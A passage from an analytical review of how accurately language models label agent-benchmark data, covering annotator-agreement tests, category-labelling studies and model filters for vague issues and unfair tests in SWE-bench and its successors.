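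A perfect score also leaves some doubt. In *The Shifted and The Overlooked*, the three graduate students found no incorrect labels among 100 samples. Even if those samples were random and the students missed nothing, the result is compatible with an error rate of up to 3.7%, or about 3,500 of the 94,145 samples. A sample of 100 tasks spread over 20 categories has only about five in each, far too few to tell whether the model handles any one category well.

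### When people disagree among themselves

A model that matches the gold label 75% of the time may be labelling poorly, or people may rarely do better on the same task. Researchers usually report human agreement alongside the model's score to help distinguish these cases, but the obvious comparisons can be misleading.

An unfair comparison can make a model look better or worse than human annotators when it is equally accurate. Suppose three people and a model each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of the people agree on 68% of tasks. The model agrees with the majority vote of the three people on 74%, because the vote cancels some individual errors, so the model appears better than the people. Scoring each person against that same majority gives 84%, because each person's own vote helped to form it, so the model then appears worse.

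Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid both problems by leaving out one person at a time. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. Their test works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the excluded person.
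2. Count the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the excluded person (ρ_f), and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model (ρ_h). Ties count for both.
3. Test whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the model is.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for having run several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

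A model can pass this test while being slightly worse than the people it replaces. Suppose that, over 100 tasks, the model matches the other annotators better than the excluded person does on 12 tasks and worse on 18, with ties on the other 70. The person is ahead by 0.06. The model wins this comparison with an allowance of 0.2, which Calderon and colleagues suggest for expert annotators, but not with 0.1, which they suggest for crowd workers.

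Whether a model passes therefore depends heavily on the allowance, ε. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset above 0.3, and nearly all failed below 0.05. They let researchers use any value they can justify. This is reasonable for a decision about costs, but readers learn little from a "pass" without knowing ε.

Their experiments covered six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed under some form of prompting. None of the datasets consisted of agent tasks. Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model passed on questions of colour, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. This variation is a good reason to test category, quality, difficulty and outcome labels separately, even if one model assigns them all.

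A model can also pass misleadingly when most of the human labels are the same. In one dataset of summaries, people rated factual consistency from 1 to 5 and gave 89% of the summaries a 5. Mistral-7B passed on this aspect largely because it gave 5s just as often, while better models that used the rest of the scale failed. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rarer labels. A judge that calls every trajectory a success would have the same advantage on a benchmark that agents nearly always solve.

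### A test for changing groups of annotators

Crowd workers often label only a few items each, which makes it hard to compare the model with any one of them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces individual labels instead of individual people. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, swaps one of the three for the model's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap. The model passes if the researchers can be 95% confident that the swap increases disagreement by no more than a tenth. If human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by at most 0.04.

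Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With prompts that told the model to reason first, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Counting each model's best prompting method raises this to 95, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the same items were used to choose the method and to run the test. Results depended heavily on the dataset. Every model passed at judging sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where human alpha was 0.90. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets.

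One dataset of small photographs has known correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test identifies good labellers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but whether a photograph shows an animal or a vehicle is a much clearer question than whether an agent did what a user wanted.

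The test is unreliable when people barely agree. The permitted loss grows with human disagreement, so a model that answers at random can start to pass once human alpha falls below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. That threshold is well below Caban's 0.67, and a pass when alpha is near 0.2 means only that the model is about as unreliable as another annotator would be.

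Both tests also compare the model with one additional human labeller, whereas a builder who has a model label a whole dataset replaces all the human labellers. Different people's mistakes partly cancel out, but a model that mislabels one kind of task is likely to do so every time. If the model and the annotators share a bias, comparing their labels can't reveal it.

### When more than one rating is defensible

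Two careful people may read the same criterion differently and both be right, although this section has so far treated disagreement as error around a single right answer. If the user asked for photos renamed "by date" and the agent used the date each file was last changed, "success" and "failure" are both defensible verdicts. Other disagreements are errors, which discussion can settle, or come from a gap in the codebook, which a new rule can close.

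Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that the usual validation method works badly when a rater finds more than one verdict reasonable. The rater must still choose one, and the method combines all the raters' choices into one gold label. People and models may choose differently for reasons unrelated to the quality of their judgement.

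This can lead a builder to choose the wrong judge. Suppose 30 of 100 trajectories are ambiguous, and people forced to choose usually call those successes. Judge A also calls them successes but gets 10 of the 70 clear cases wrong. Judge B calls them failures and gets every clear case right. Against forced-choice gold labels, A scores 90% and B scores 70%, although only A made a mistake.

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for every rating they consider reasonable, called a response set, and scoring judges against those sets. Judge B would then score 100% and judge A would stay at 90%. In their experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected by forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

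Response sets make the comparison between judges fairer, but they don't settle which verdict a benchmark builder should use. On those trajectories, judges A and B would give the same agent success rates that differ by about 30 percentage points, mostly because of verdicts that raters accept as reasonable. The builder would still have to specify the intended date in the instruction or report the agent's score under both readings.

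## How accurate are category labels?

In studies from 2026 that scored models on agent-related data, the best model typically matched people's category labels on 69% to 98% of items. Models did best when a description stated what the category depended on, and worst when they had to work out what a person meant or what a task implied. The studies cover different material, from business workflows to users' prompts, so the scores are a better guide to which categories are hard than to which model is best.

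### Categories that the description gives away

The highest scores come from a question with two possible answers. Ju asked GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether each of 65 business workflows needs coordination, meaning that one worker's output can invalidate another's. Dividing a budget among divisions needs it, because each request reduces what is left for the others. Market analyses of five regions don't, because someone can combine the reports afterwards. Ju tried two prompts with each model, one with only the definitions and one with five yes-or-no tests, such as whether the sub-tasks draw on a shared pool. All four combinations matched Ju's own labels on at least 95% of workflows, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of at least 0.88. The tests didn't reliably help, since GPT-4.1 mini's errors rose from one to three with them and Claude's fell from three to one.

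The workflows were probably easy to sort. All 17 that need coordination involve sharing out a limited resource, and most of their descriptions begin with "allocate", "assign" or "schedule". The others tend to begin with verbs such as "analyze", "develop" or "prepare", so a program that read only the first word would do well. Ju considers the most dangerous error to be missing an unstated constraint in a task that looks independent, such as writing several reports that must not contradict each other. These 65 descriptions give little evidence of whether a model would notice such a constraint.

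The labels also depend on how Ju imagined the work being divided. When he reconsidered ten workflows under a different but reasonable division, three changed category. For example, assigning technicians to jobs no longer needs coordination if each region has its own technicians. Although the models reproduced Ju's labels almost perfectly, another careful person might have labelled some workflows differently.

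*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared security labels from OpenAI's o1 and human annotators for 80 tools that an agent can call. Both worked independently from the same tool descriptions and labelled five attributes. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 1.00 for where the tool acts (on the local machine, an outside service or a physical device), 0.92 for whether its output could contain untrusted content, 0.89 for whether it reads, writes or executes, and 0.87 for whether it returns personal data. It was lowest, at 0.77, for sensitivity, a three-level rating of how much harm the tool could do. Labellers can usually find where a tool acts in its description, but they have to work out the possible harm themselves.

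In one case, o1 rated a tool that opens web pages as low in sensitivity, whereas the annotators chose "moderate" because the tool could lead a user to a phishing site. Under o1's rating, a security rule that applies only to moderate and high ratings would not cover the tool. Ji and colleagues therefore kept human review of the model's labels.

The reported overall kappa is 0.95, although the values for the five separate attributes average 0.89. The overall figure is probably higher because all the labels were pooled before it was calculated. "Read" is not a plausible answer to a question about where a tool acts, so pooling the attributes makes chance agreement rare and raises kappa. The separate values are a better guide for anyone who plans to use a particular attribute.

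### Categories that need interpretation

Real users' prompts are harder to sort than tidy descriptions. Baumann and colleagues tested models on six labelling jobs for SWE-chat, their dataset of coding-agent sessions. They tried 9 to 11 models on each job, with two to four wordings of the labelling prompt, and compared the results with 100 gold labels. Four jobs concern the user. The intent label gives the main purpose of a prompt, such as debugging or understanding existing code. The pushback label records whether the user is correcting the agent, rejecting its work, reporting a failure or doing none of these, and a simpler version records only whether there is any pushback. The persona label describes the user's behaviour over a whole session, such as "expert nitpicker" or "vague requester". The other two jobs label the project's domain and audience.

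| Label | Options | Two people agreed | Average person matched gold (at most) | Best model matched gold | Weakest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 8 | 76% | 88% | 76% | 59% |
| Type of pushback | 4 | 89% | 94% | 74% | 63% |
| Any pushback | 2 | 94% | 97% | 83% | 69% |
| Persona | 4 | 79% | 89% | 69% | 46% |
| Project domain | 3 | not measured | not measured | 81% | 55% |
| Project audience | 4 | not measured | not measured | 84% | 69% |

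On intent, the two people agreed with each other on 76% of prompts, and the best model matched the gold labels, which the two people settled together, on 76%. These figures aren't directly comparable. Where the two people disagreed, the gold label could match at most one of them, so on average each person matched the gold labels on at most 76% + 24%/2 = 88% of prompts. The fourth column of the table gives this upper limit for each job. A third person would probably score lower, because the two people's own labels helped to form the gold ones. The gap between the best model and a person on intent is therefore likely to be under 12 points. The gap on pushback is larger, and the two people's part in forming the gold labels is unlikely to explain all of it.

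The model scores are also somewhat inflated, because Baumann and colleagues chose the best of up to 44 combinations of model and wording using the same 100 labels on which they report its score. Even without this selection, 76 correct out of 100 is consistent with a true accuracy of 67% to 83%. Most of the models tested on intent scored within that range, so the seven-point lead of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 over GPT-5.4 may not hold on new prompts.

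Some differences between models are too large to be chance, and which models do best depends on the label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched 78% of the project domains and 83% of the audiences, among the best results for both, but only 46% of the personas. The much cheaper GPT-5 mini matched 69% of the personas.

The human check on the project labels was also weaker, because one annotator set them and the other reviewed them. This means there is no rate of agreement between independent annotators to compare with the models' 81% and 84%. The reviewer may also have missed some of the first annotator's mistakes.

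To judge pushback, a model has to read the whole conversation up to that point, which made Claude Opus and Sonnet too expensive to test. Cost also affected the choice of model for the full dataset, which was labelled with the small Qwen 3.5 9B. Qwen was right about whether pushback was present in 79% of cases and about its type in 67%, compared with 83% and 74% for GPT-5.4. Baumann and colleagues advise against taking any of the model-made labels at face value and suggest using them mainly to find sessions worth reading. This seems right for pushback, because an error rate of about one in five in detecting it is tolerable in a search tool but leaves a lot of doubt about their finding that users push back in 45.7% of turns.

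### Several labels for one item

A model that assigns a single category makes one decision per item. If an item can have several labels, the model has to decide whether each label applies, and it can add wrong labels or miss correct ones.

In *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026) studied files in which developers use ordinary language to describe recurring jobs for an agent, such as investigating failed tests every 12 hours. They defined 42 types of instruction, such as "Resource Budget", which covers limits on time, retries or cost. Two of the researchers independently labelled a random sample of 294 files, then settled their differences. They excluded six files they could not label, which probably made the models' job slightly easier. The remaining 288 files had an average of 14.6 labels each.

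Three models then labelled the same files. Each received the 42 definitions, with rules for what to exclude, and had to cite the lines that supported each label. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, and with one example per label it agreed with the final human labels on 86.8% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.715 and an F1 (the combination of precision and recall) of 0.818. The 86.8% counts every label that both the model and the people left out as an agreement. People left out about 65% of the possible labels, so a model that assigned none would agree with them on about 65% of decisions.

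Before their discussion, the two researchers agreed on 83.6% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.61. By the same calculation as for SWE-chat, each would match the final labels in about 92% of decisions on average, some five points more than Gemini. They differed most on "Local Workspace", the label for instructions to use local files or commands, which one assigned to 145 files and the other to 81. Part of the error attributed to a model on a label like this may come from the researchers' own difficulty in deciding where it applies.

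### Models often add labels

Gemini assigned 15.9 labels per file, about 8% more than the human labellers did. The excess was largest for "Domain Context", which marks files that explain a subject to the agent, such as the rules of a protocol. The human labellers put 98 files in this category and Gemini put 174. Gemini found 91 of the 98 but added 83 others, so its recall was 93% and its precision 52%. An estimate of how many files explain a subject would therefore be 60% using Gemini's labels, compared with 34% using the human ones.

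Khelifi and colleagues traced one of these additions to a file that told the agent to search a text for mentions of emulators and listed several cloud services by name. Gemini cited that line as domain context, although it only names the services without explaining them. The model seems to have confused knowledge the instruction supplies with knowledge the work requires. The same confusion could affect the labelling of the instruction to rename photos by the date they were taken. An agent has to know that cameras store this date inside the file, but the instruction doesn't include that information.

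The published precision and recall also show how many labels each model assigned. Recall divided by precision gives the ratio of the model's labels to the people's, and multiplying this by 14.6 gives the model's labels per file:

| Model | No examples | One example per label | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.5 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 15.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.1 | 15.7 | 15.4 | 15.1 |
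| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.5 | 13.3 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

Gemini and GLM added the most extra labels when they had only definitions, and examples brought their totals closer to the human total. GPT-OSS assigned almost exactly as many labels as the human labellers without examples, and fewer than them with examples. Only some models therefore add extra labels, and only on some label sets. A matching total also doesn't mean that the labels are right, since over a quarter of those GPT-OSS assigned without examples were wrong.

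The direction of the error also varies between labels. Gemini missed 46 files that should have had the label "Rule Conformance", which marks instructions to check something against a standard, and wrongly applied it to 33 others. A correction that removed a fixed share of all Gemini's labels would increase this undercount.

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*. They used a model to check about 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks against five criteria. To validate the model's labels, they labelled 54 papers themselves, with two people on each. The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha.

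| Criterion | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and model | Papers people said met it | Papers the model said met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks form a connected process | 0.63 | 0.29 | 8.8% | 27.3% |
| Tasks are realistic | 0.73 | 0.58 | 46.9% | 63.6% |
| Specific to the public sector | 0.73 | 0.79 | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Reports cost | 0.64 | 1.00 | 8.1% | 6.1% |
| Reports fairness | 0.48 | 0.79 | 8.8% | 9.1% |

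The first two criteria call for judgement about how tasks relate to each other and to real work, and the model marked both as met more often than the people did. It found three times as many connected processes. Many benchmark papers describe tasks with several steps, and a model could easily mistake such a task for a connected process, in which one task depends on the result of another.

The high scores in the last three rows should be treated with some caution. All the model's percentages are multiples of one thirty-third, which suggests that the comparison covered 33 papers. If so, the perfect score on cost depends on just two papers that report cost. Rystrøm and colleagues also say they kept only items on which the annotators agreed, to make the labels more reliable. This would remove the hardest papers, which may be why the model appears to agree with people better than they agree with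 each other. They also revised the prompt until the model's labels matched the experts' well enough, so the scores probably overstate how well the model would do on new papers.

The study's main finding is that no benchmark meets all the criteria. It argues that the model's errors make this conclusion safer, because a generous model would be more likely to find a benchmark that qualifies. The argument works for the first two criteria. It is weaker for relevance to the public sector, because there the model was stricter than the people. That criterion is one of the two that rule out the most papers.

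In every error in Ju's study, a model labelled a workflow as needing coordination when Ju had labelled it as not needing any. This fits the pattern of models' labels attributing more to a task than people's do, but the four combinations made only eight errors in total. Since 48 of the 65 workflows don't need coordination, eight random errors would all fall among those 48 about 9% of the time. The combinations probably shared some errors, which weakens the evidence further. Ju's five tests also favour coordination by design, because a "yes" to any of the first four is enough to label a workflow as needing it.

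Some of the added labels may be correct. Labelling 288 files with 42 labels takes 12,096 decisions, and a person can easily overlook a minor instruction in a long file. Khelifi and colleagues note that their example doesn't show that every extra label is unsupported. A person could check by judging a random sample of the added labels without knowing whether they came from the model or another annotator.

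### What makes a category hard

Labelling improved with fewer options when Baumann and colleagues merged three types of pushback into one. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 74% to 83%, and agreement between the two human labellers rose from 89% to 94%. About a third of GPT-5.4's errors were therefore confusions between types of pushback, which don't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the user was dissatisfied. Across studies, however, the number of options is a poor predictor of accuracy. Gemini reached a kappa of 0.715 with 42 labels, while Rystrøm and colleagues' model reached an alpha of 0.29 on a single criterion.

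The kind of evidence seems to matter more. If a paper reports cost, a model can find it in a figure or a table, but the model has to infer from a benchmark's design whether its tasks form a connected process, because no single sentence establishes this. The tool labels show the same pattern, with perfect agreement on where a tool acts and the lowest agreement on how much harm it could do.

Allowing only one label creates a different problem when a request has several purposes. For example, a user who asks an agent to fix a failing test and commit the result is asking for debugging, testing and version control. The intent label in SWE-chat records only the primary purpose, and two careful people can disagree about which purpose that is. This may partly explain why the human labellers agreed on only 76% of prompts. Allowing several labels removes the need to choose, but it introduces the additions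 and omissions that Khelifi and colleagues found.

Subjective categories are harder for people, but human agreement only loosely predicts how well models do. People agreed more on the type of pushback than on intent, yet the best model did slightly worse on pushback type than on intent. The long transcripts may be the reason, since the model has to connect a short complaint with something the agent did many turns earlier. Even when high human agreement shows that a category is clear to people, a builder still has to test whether a model can apply it.

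Finally, a label can be accurate but uninformative. Baumann and colleagues had models label the intent of each prompt without the surrounding conversation. A reply such as "yes, do that" then belongs under "other", whatever the user was agreeing to. The models put 31.5% of all prompts in that category. Labelling such replies "other" follows the codebook, but the resulting shares for debugging or writing code leave out much of what users wanted.

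### Occupations and topics

Several large studies from 2026 sort agent tasks by occupation or subject, which involves most of these difficulties. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) used a model to map 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to areas of work and skills from O\*NET, in an analysis spanning 1,016 occupations, and checked the quality of the labels by hand. Benchmark tasks often state what to do without listing the activities involved, so the model has to infer them. Gemini added the most labels in this situation. If the mapping adds labels in the same way, benchmarks will appear to cover more kinds of work than they do. The rarest kinds would be the most affected, since wrongly assigning 1% of the tasks to a neglected field would give it about 720 tasks.

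Labelling errors affect broad findings less than narrow ones. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites a study which found that people in knowledge-intensive occupations use Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, the most. Mislabelling an accountant as a financial analyst would not change that result, because both occupations are knowledge-intensive, but it would affect a comparison of the two.

Privacy rules also limit what companies can check by hand when they study their own users. OpenAI's analysis of its coding agent, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), relied on automated classifiers so that researchers would not read the underlying messages. Anthropic used a privacy-preserving method to analyse coding sessions from about 235,000 people.

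Companies could instead measure accuracy on sessions that users have agreed to publish, such as those in SWE-chat. But Baumann and colleagues warn that SWE-chat's users are early adopters of an open-source tool and that about 16% of the sessions come from the tool's own code repository. A classifier that does well on these sessions may do worse on the private projects of ordinary companies.

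## Can a model tell whether a task is well specified and fairly tested?

Models can find most tasks with clearly unfair tests if the prompt explains what makes a test unfair. They are less reliable at judging whether an instruction is clear enough to follow, but people often disagree about that too. Nearly all the evidence comes from programming tasks, because OpenAI has published human quality labels for 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench.

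Builders try to remove faulty tasks because an agent can do sensible work on them and still fail, as with the photo task. A SWE-bench task gives the agent a project's code and an issue (a bug report or feature request), then grades the agent's changes with tests it never sees. Those tests come from the developers' own fix and may reject other fixes that work. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the issue reports that a machine-learning library ignores a setting called "copy". To pass, the agent has to add a warning whose exact wording the developers settled in a discussion it can't see. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-rebench* that such a task wrongly penalises the agent in training.

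### The human labels behind SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI worked with 93 software developers, who first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that its engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers independently reviewed each of the 1,699 tasks. They rated how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions, each on a scale from 0 to 3, with 2 and 3 counting as severe. They also estimated how long a fix would take and noted any other major faults.

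OpenAI used the most severe of the three labels for each task. Under this rule, 38.3% of the issues counted as too vague, 61.1% of the tasks counted as having unfair tests, and 68.3% of the tasks were rejected on at least one ground. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on this set, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. The new set has fewer long tasks, which explains part of the rise, but agents' success rates also rose within difficulty levels.

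Under the worst-label rule, a faulty task is removed even if two of the three reviewers overlook the fault, but a good task is also discarded if one reviewer wrongly flags it. If each reviewer wrongly flagged 10% of good tasks, and their errors were independent, the three would discard 27% of them. OpenAI accepted losing some good tasks to be more confident in the ones it kept. The filtering also changes what the benchmark measures. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that tasks with clearly written issues and unambiguous solutions are a biased sample of real programming work.

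The reviewers often disagreed, according to counts in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026). Of roughly 650 issues that at least one reviewer considered too vague, all three agreed on only 61. For unfair tests, they agreed on 321 of about 1,040. These counts imply a Fleiss' kappa between 0.10 and 0.41 for clarity and between 0.36 and 0.44 for tests. Both ranges are well below Caban's minimum of 0.67, so a model that disagrees with one of these labels is not necessarily wrong.

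### Faults that reviewers missed

Many faulty tasks got past all three reviewers. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found material faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced details of one particular fix, such as a function name that the issue never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the issue didn't ask for. One of these tasks came from a code change that fixed three issues, but the agent received only one of them.

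The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. A passing grade on a faulty task can also mislead. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning drew on release notes for the software. The model had probably seen the missing details in training.

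OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but retracted the recommendation in July 2026 after finding similar faults. The Decoder reports that one task's description specified a single space, while the hidden test required two. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, which compared models with people directly. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, while human reviewers judged 249 broken.

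The filter's precision was therefore about 87%, judged by the human verdicts. Its recall is unknown because the reviewers did not examine the 445 tasks it had passed. The investigator agents were more lenient than the human reviewers, especially about tests that accept incomplete work. That fault was the reviewers' most common choice for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

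### Training a model on the labels

For *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model, on OpenAI's human labels. The model receives the issue, the original fix and the tests, and predicts separately whether the issue is clear and whether the tests are fair. On 413 examples held back from training, it was right about clarity 79% of the time and about fairness 67%.

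The higher figure is less impressive because 329 of the 413 issues were clear, so a program that always answered "clear" would be right 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model's weighted F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores, weighted by their size) was 0.76, compared with 0.71 for that program, so it did recognise some vague issues. For tests, always giving the more common answer would be right only 56% of the time, so the model had learned more about judging tests.

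Badertdinov and colleagues attached these predictions to their 21,336 tasks as metadata instead of deleting the tasks that scored badly. Users can then decide how much to trust them.

### What high precision does to a dataset

In the successor, *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) do delete tasks. They tested several prompts for judging clarity on OpenAI's 1,699 labelled tasks, and the one they chose had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.10.

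The results table doesn't state whether a "positive" is a clear issue or a vague one, but the reported accuracy implies that it is a vague one. Vague issues make up 38.3% of the tasks. If they are the positives, a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.10 give an accuracy of 65%, which matches the table. If clear issues were the positives, accuracy would be only 43%. The prompt therefore flagged a tenth of the vague issues, and most of the issues it flagged were vague.

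The published precision and recall also show approximately what each prompt would do to the 1,699 tasks:

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | Vague tasks removed | Clear tasks removed | Vague share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | n/a | n/a | 0 | 0 | 38% |
| OpenAI's rubric | 0.75 | 0.24 | 156 | 52 | 33% |
| Rubric with advice added by GPT-5.2 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 260 | 134 | 30% |
| Rubric with the original fix and tests (chosen) | 0.83 | 0.10 | 65 | 13 | 36% |

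The chosen prompt removes very few clear tasks, but it barely changes the dataset. The prompt with GPT-5.2's advice removes four times as many vague tasks, but also 13% of the clear ones. Badertdinov and colleagues say that precision is particularly important for their filter. This makes sense if good tasks are scarce, but the team started with more than 41,000 tasks. For a training set of that size, losing some clear tasks may do less harm than keeping most of the vague ones.

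Showing the model the original fix and tests may have made vague issues look clearer than they were, because a short complaint can seem to point to the fix once the reader knows it. But recall was also low with OpenAI's rubric alone, when none of the seven models tested found more than 24% of the vague issues. Part of the reason is the worst-label rule, which counts an issue as vague if even one reviewer objected. But the models were also more lenient than people. Judging from the counts of unanimous verdicts, an average reviewer flagged between 40% and 70% of the issues counted as vague.

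The scores in the table may not describe the filter that built the final dataset. That filter removed a task unless all three models rated its issue as clear. In the experiments, the "consensus" version of three models had even higher precision and lower recall than one model, which suggests that it flagged a task only when all three models did. The final filter removed 20% of the tasks that reached it, whereas the chosen prompt flagged about 5% of the test tasks. However, the new tasks came from many more projects, and this stage may also have removed some for containing sensitive information. The final filter's precision and recall are therefore unknown.

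The rule for combining human labels also affects how accurate a model appears. SPICE, an earlier labelling tool, reached 87.3% accuracy on clarity when its developers compared it with the majority label on 110 tasks. When Badertdinov and colleagues tested its prompt against the worst label each task received, accuracy was 66% and recall was 0.34. Fewer issues count as vague under a majority rule, so a lenient model agrees with the labels more often.

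### Learning from past mistakes

EXLABEL, the system that *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* introduced in October 2026, doesn't retrain the model. Instead, it builds a collection of written lessons from tasks that people have already labelled:

1. A model summarises the type of task, what the issue asks for and what the tests check.
2. The system searches the collection, which starts out empty, for lessons with similar words or meanings. It takes the ten closest and has the model choose the three most useful.
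3. The model labels the task using those lessons, then compares its answer with the human label and the reviewers' notes.
4. It writes a lesson about how to understand the problem, what leads to a correct judgement and, if it was wrong, what it overlooked. It can also edit or delete older lessons.

For a new task, EXLABEL retrieves lessons in the same way and predicts a label. In one example, the issue asks developers to retire a feature of Django, a web framework, and the tests check the exact text of a warning. People had labelled the tests unfair because the issue doesn't give the text. Without lessons, the model took the match between the tests and the original fix as a sign that the tests were fair. Two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, found similar checks elsewhere in the project and concluded that the exact text was intended. EXLABEL retrieved a lesson about tests that reject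 reasonable alternatives and labelled the tests unfair, as people had.

The paper also presents SWE-TQ, a benchmark for this kind of labelling. Its Python part uses OpenAI's labels, and its multilingual part uses labels for tasks in seven other programming languages. The researchers kept only tasks on which all the human reviewers agreed, then removed some whose labels broke the written criteria. This left 2,983 tasks for clarity and 2,572 for tests, most of which serve as material for lessons. The table gives EXLABEL's results on the remaining tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, counting a faulty task as a positive:

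| Label | Faulty tasks | Precision | Recall | F1 | Best F1 of five other methods | Good tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity, Python | 18 of 300 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 53% | 3% |
| Clarity, multilingual | 26 of 573 | 22% | 35% | 27% | 21% | 6% |
| Tests, Python | 56 of 165 | 69% | 93% | 79% | 76% | 21% |
| Tests, multilingual | 62 of 348 | 30% | 60% | 40% | 39% | 30% |

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reports that EXLABEL improves F1 by 18% to 50% over the best alternative, averaged over three models. These are relative gains, and the absolute scores are more informative. EXLABEL does well on Python tests, but in the multilingual set most of the tasks it flags are sound. The clarity scores are uncertain because there are few vague issues. EXLABEL found 11 of the 18 vague issues in Python, which is compatible with a true recall of 39% to 80%.

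SWE-TQ is probably easier than ordinary labelling. It leaves out every task on which reviewers disagreed, which is 35% of OpenAI's tasks for clarity and 42% for tests. The cleaning also removed 148 Python tasks, about 22% of those whose tests all the reviewers had accepted, mainly because the tests required an exact error message that the issue didn't give. The reviewers had apparently made a striking number of mistakes, but removing these tasks lets a model nearly always match the gold label by treating any test that requires an unstated error message as unfair.

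### Does filtering improve a trained model?

The researchers also tested whether EXLABEL's labels improve training. They took 5,000 tasks from SWE-rebench, removed those that a method flagged for either fault, and trained a nine-billion-parameter model on successful attempts at the rest. They tested the trained model on SWE-bench Verified.

| Filter | Tasks removed | Successful attempts used | Verified tasks solved |
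|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,309 | 54.4% |
| Same model without lessons | 2,140 | 1,424 | 51.0% |
| Best alternative (similar labelled examples) | 2,248 | 1,390 | 57.8% |
| EXLABEL | 3,276 | 1,087 | 66.2% |

EXLABEL's filter improved the result by 11.8 percentage points with fewer than half as many successful attempts. Filtering without lessons made the result slightly worse than not filtering, so which tasks are removed seems to matter more than how many. With 500 test tasks, the lead over the best alternative is too large to be explained by chance in the test alone. However, the paper gives only one result per filter, and a second training run might give a different one.

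The result may overstate how much the filter would help on other tasks. EXLABEL learned from the same human labels that determined which tasks entered SWE-bench Verified, so it may have selected training tasks for their resemblance to that benchmark as well as for their quality.

### Asking about one fault at a time

The most accurate filter so far checks for a single fault and needs no past labels. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the issue and the tests, but not the original fix. They asked each model whether every correct fix a competent developer might write would pass the tests. Each model had to list what the tests require, mark which requirements the issue leaves open and, for each of these, describe a reasonable fix that would violate it. A task is flagged only if both models object.

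On tasks held out during prompt development, the pair flagged 100 of the 112 known to have unfair tests (89%) and 4 of the 94 known to be sound (4%). Claude alone did just as well, while GPT alone flagged 18% of the sound tasks. Even a one-paragraph prompt found 72% of the unfair tests in the development set, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna without lessons found only 4 of the 56 (7%) in SWE-TQ's Python set. The models and tasks differ, but the gap suggests that much of EXLABEL's benefit in finding unfair tests comes from telling the model what to look for.

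Aggarwal and Hu's test cases were also clear. Three reviewers had agreed on many of the unfair tests, and nearly every leading agent had solved the sound tasks. In calculating the 89%, Aggarwal and Hu also counted any flag on a faulty task as a success, even if the model's reason was wrong. They cite Task Verification Bench, a study of similar tools, which found that this way of counting can overstate recall by up to 54 percentage points.

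Across whole benchmarks, the pair flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of public SWE-bench Pro tasks. The Pro figure is higher than the 34% that OpenAI's reviewers judged broken for any reason. Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks known to be sound, so they couldn't measure false flags there.

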